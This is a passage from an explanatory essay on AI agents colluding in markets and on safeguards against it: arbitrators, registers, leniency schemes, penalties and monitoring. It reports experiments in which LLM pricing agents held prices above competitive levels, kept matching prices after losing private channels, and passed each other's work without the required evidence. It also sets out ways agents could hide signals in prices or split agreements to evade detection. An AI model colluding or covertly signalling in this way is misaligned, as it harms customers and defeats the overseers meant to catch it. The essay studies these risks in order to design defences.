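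Forethought also worries that the confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise or a small group plot a coup. The essay describes a dilemma for a service that introduces people with matching interests. If the service shares their data widely, companies and governments can use it for surveillance, but if it keeps the data completely private, criminals can find one another unseen. Forethought isn't yet confident about which tools are best to build.

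The argument from inevitability depends on who adopts the tools first. Forethought expects that businesses will have commercial reasons to adopt many of them, and that governments and large publics will be slower. If so, speeding up the whole field could give small, rich groups an advantage of several years. The argument is stronger for tools that customers, voters or diplomats would otherwise get late, and for safeguards that would be hard to add later.

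### An arbitrator that refuses unlawful terms

Courts refuse to enforce illegal contracts, and an AI arbitrator could do the same. Forethought sketches an arbitrator that would flag terms that may be unenforceable before anyone signs. It could check whether the parties compete, whether the contract fixes a price or quota, and who would pay more as a result. This resembles law-following AI, except that the arbitrator would judge its customers' conduct as well as its own.

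A fairly accurate check would still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 contracts are collusive, and the arbitrator flags 90 percent of these but also 1 percent of the lawful ones. It would flag 90 collusive contracts and 999 lawful ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. Refusing every flagged contract would hurt mostly honest parties. A human could review the flags, but this would take time and expose confidential terms.

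Colluders could disguise their terms. The steel cartel of 1926 fined countries that exceeded their quotas, and a modern cartel might call such a fine an environmental levy. Colluders could also divide the agreement among several services. One would compare sales with a list of numbers, another would hold the deposits, and a third would pay them out when it received a code. Each task would look ordinary on its own. To detect the cartel, the services would have to share information about their customers, which would weaken the confidentiality that lawful customers want.

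Colluders could also run an openly available model themselves, though they would then lose the service's neutral operator. A refusal rule is therefore likely to stop casual colluders and make collusion harder for determined ones.

### Registers and regulators

Registration relies less on the arbitrator's judgement. A register could record an agreement's parties, its subject and a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text. Licensed arbitrators, inspectors and escrow services would then enforce only registered agreements. Similarly, Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties and bars parties from invoking an unregistered treaty before a UN body.

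A cartel could register a harmless-looking text and keep its real quotas in a side letter. But the arbitrator would enforce only the registered text, so the members would still have to police the quotas themselves. The disguise works only if the registered terms lead to the same payments as the quotas, as with the false environmental levy. An official who saw the parties' names might then ask why four rival steelmakers needed such a levy.

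Regulators could open a random sample of registered texts. At 10 percent a year, an agreement that lasted eight years would have a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being reviewed. Registering every small contract would be far too expensive, so the duty to register might cover only agreements between competitors, or those with large automatic penalties. Colluders would then try to look like a supplier and a customer, perhaps by routing their deal through a software company.

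### Private channels between agents

A marketplace could block private messages between competing sellers' agents. This would remove the easiest way to agree on a price and the clearest way to threaten an agent that breaks the agreement. But Anthropic's agents kept matching prices through a public board after they lost their private channel.

Prices can carry messages. The last two digits of a price can take 100 values, so agents that shared a code could signal a proposal by charging $19.37 instead of $19.50. A marketplace could round prices to the nearest 50 cents, but agents could still signal through the timing or order of their listings. Showing rivals' prices only after a delay would slow retaliation and so make cheating on a cartel more tempting. But customers need current prices, and a firm can see them by posing as a customer.

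### Copying the measures that work on people

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures that governments and companies use against human colluders into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The table gives examples and a weakness of each.

| Measure | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Weakness |
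|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The World Bank barred a construction company from its projects for two years | Lower the agent's reward, remove its tools or exclude it from the market | The owner can relaunch a slightly altered agent under a new name |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | The first cartel member to confess escapes a fine | Spare the first agent that reports with its logs, or pay other agents to report | Agents may file false reports against competitors |
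| Monitoring and auditing | Software looks for suspicious patterns in bids for public contracts | Record messages, prices and memory, and replay random episodes | Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others unseen | Delay information about rivals, shuffle partners and add new agents | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
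| Governance | Independent observers sit in on procurement meetings | Separate overseers from operators, release agents in stages and keep a way to shut them down | The overseer may join the collusion |

Idowu and colleagues did not test the proposals in their mapping. They recommend using agents from different developers, but Lee cites an experiment by other researchers in which mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion. Sanctions also depend on knowing which agent to punish. A company can copy, retrain or rename an agent at almost no cost, so it could evade a ban on "Model A" by opening an account for "Model A.1" the next morning. Tying each agent's record to its owner would solve much of this problem. An owner could still set up a new company, but that costs more than renaming an agent.

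### When it pays to confess first

Leniency programs weaken trust between colluders by rewarding a member that reports the cartel. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN received immunity from a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Using the payoffs from the start, suppose that two firms each earn 10 a month in a cartel and 5 a month without it. The authorities have a 2 percent chance of finding the cartel each month, and would then fine each firm 100. If neither firm ever confesses, the value V of the cartel to each satisfies

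V = 10 + 0.93 × (0.98 × V + 0.02 × (71.4 − 100)),

which gives V = 106.9. A firm that confesses first pays no fine but loses the cartel, so it has 71.4, and its partner has 71.4 − 100 = −28.6. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being first and expects 21.4. Suppose also that if neither confesses this month, neither ever will.

| This firm | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
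|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 106.9 | −28.6 |
| Confesses | 71.4 | 21.4 |

Staying silent leaves a firm 35.5 better off than confessing if its partner also stays silent, and 50 worse off if the partner confesses. Confessing is the better choice once the firm thinks its partner is more than about 41 percent likely to confess. If an investigation raises the monthly chance of discovery from 2 to 5 percent, the value of the cartel falls to 74.4 and that threshold falls to 6 percent. Leniency therefore works best when the authorities already look likely to succeed.

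A reward of 36 for the first to confess would make confessing the better choice whatever the partner did. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect generous rewards.

Colluders could respond by putting deposits in a smart contract, with each firm losing its deposit to its partner if it confesses first. The contract can't observe a private confession, but the authority's published decision may show who received immunity. If each deposit is 50, the first to confess has 71.4 − 50 = 21.4, and its partner has −28.6 + 50 = 21.4. Staying silent is then never worse than confessing, so the deposits end the race to confess. The authorities could restore it by confiscating the deposits or raising the reward.

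### Would AI agents race to confess?

The race to confess depends on the two sides having separate interests. If one company owned both agents, it would add up their results, so silence would be worth 213.8 to it and a confession by one agent only 42.8. Agents that check each other's work inside a single company are in this position, so leniency for one of them does little unless the company rewards each agent separately.

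Agents that share a model pose a different problem. Two copies facing the same choice will often choose alike, so one may rarely confess while the other stays silent. An agent that expected this would stay silent, because joint silence yields 106.9 and joint confession yields 21.4. The reward for confessing first would have to exceed about 171 to make joint confession more attractive. But the same similarity could make every copy confess. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all defected at the same moment. A developer that managed to train a model to report collusion would also have trained all its copies.

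An agent may also collude unknowingly, like the pricing agents that learned a fixed mark-up, and so have no conspiracy to reveal. For such cases, Idowu and colleagues discuss a rule Banerjee proposed in 2023 that needs no confession. It guarantees the revenue of the first firm to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In the worked example, a firm that cheats on the cartel earns 15 for a month and 5 a month afterwards. If the guarantee raised the later income to 10, cheating would always beat staying in the cartel. If every firm expected this, prices would fall at once and no firm would ever claim the guarantee.

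The guarantee's weak point is that punishment is hard to tell from competition, since a rival that lowers its price to win back customers looks much the same. Two firms could also stage a price war to collect the guarantee. Among the language-model pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, so the guarantee would give most of the others little extra reason to cut prices.

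### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three interventions in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods without exchanging messages. The competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925. Garra's cautious instruction told agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, and the aggressive one reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods, with seven runs for each combination.

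| Intervention | Price, cautious instruction | Price, aggressive instruction | Cautious runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty for high prices | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

The warning added two sentences to the agents' instructions, while the penalty changed the profits they saw without any explanation. Garra calculated a chance of detection that rose with the average price over the past 25 periods, multiplied it by each firm's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from that firm's profit. The third seller was a simple program that chose a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period.

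Agents given the aggressive instruction did not overprice, so there was nothing to correct. Under the cautious instruction, the penalty removed most of the overpricing and the warning removed a little over half. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but part of it was ordinary competition, because an extra seller lowers the competitive price to 1.389. The agents priced below even that, so they earned less than they could have.

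The penalty looks weaker against a deliberate cartel. Two firms that both charged the monopoly price would each make 33.7 per period before the penalty and 17.4 after it, less than the 22.3 they would each make by competing. But if both charged 1.65, each would keep 26.9 after the penalty, about 20 percent more than by competing. A cartel that worked out the penalty formula could settle on that price, though Garra's agents apparently did not discover the formula. A real authority would also have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly.

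Garra acknowledges that this study is exploratory, since it covers only seven runs with one model. A larger experiment had a similar result for warnings. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose how much of several products to sell. The agents could collude by dividing the products between them. In one condition, they received a written ban on collusion. In another, a public rulebook listed the sanctions, and software checked the market results, applied the sanctions and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of the 90 runs without rules to 5.6 percent with enforced rules. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

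Penalties may work less well once agents have formed a habit. Cahyono waited until pairs of agents were passing each other's work without the required evidence, then deducted ten points each time they did so. Without an explanation, the deduction made no significant difference. With a message naming the violation, the rate of such passes fell from 83 to 19 percent for GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100 to 82 percent for DeepSeek and from 100 to 86 percent for Gemini. The penalty was mild, since ten points only cancelled what an agent earned by correctly passing sound work. The result suggests that authorities should tell agents and their owners what they did wrong, and act before the habit forms.

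### Lost cooperation and the power of the overseer

A safeguard that stops agents colluding may also stop them cooperating. Suppose two delivery companies each send a half-empty lorry to the same town. Their agents could save fuel by sharing one lorry, but they would have to exchange routes, customers and costs, the same information they would need to divide the market between them. If the marketplace blocked every private message, the companies would lose the saving. They could keep most of it if the agents talked through a neutral service that passed on only the details of the shared journey.

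Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties may also make agents too cautious to cooperate, even where the rules allow it. In *CoopEval*, binding contracts and mediators brought large gains, which a developer would give up by training a model to avoid all binding deals. Safeguards that apply only to competitors setting prices or quotas would do less damage than making models suspicious of agreements in general.

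The overseer also becomes a danger. An office that could read every registered agreement would know which companies planned to merge, which unions planned to strike and which opposition parties had formed an alliance. Its staff could trade on the information, and a government could use it to break up an opposition alliance. Splitting the decryption key between a regulator and a court would help, as would a public record of how many agreements they had opened. An AI inspector could answer narrow questions, such as whether an agreement between competitors mentions prices, without showing anyone the text. But the regulator and the court may answer to the same government, and whoever trains the inspector decides what it looks for.

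States would not accept such an office for their own treaties, since no regulator has authority over them. They could still publish that a treaty exists and what it limits, while keeping the inspection data between themselves. A third country would then know enough to object, though it would have to trust the parties' account of whether they were complying.
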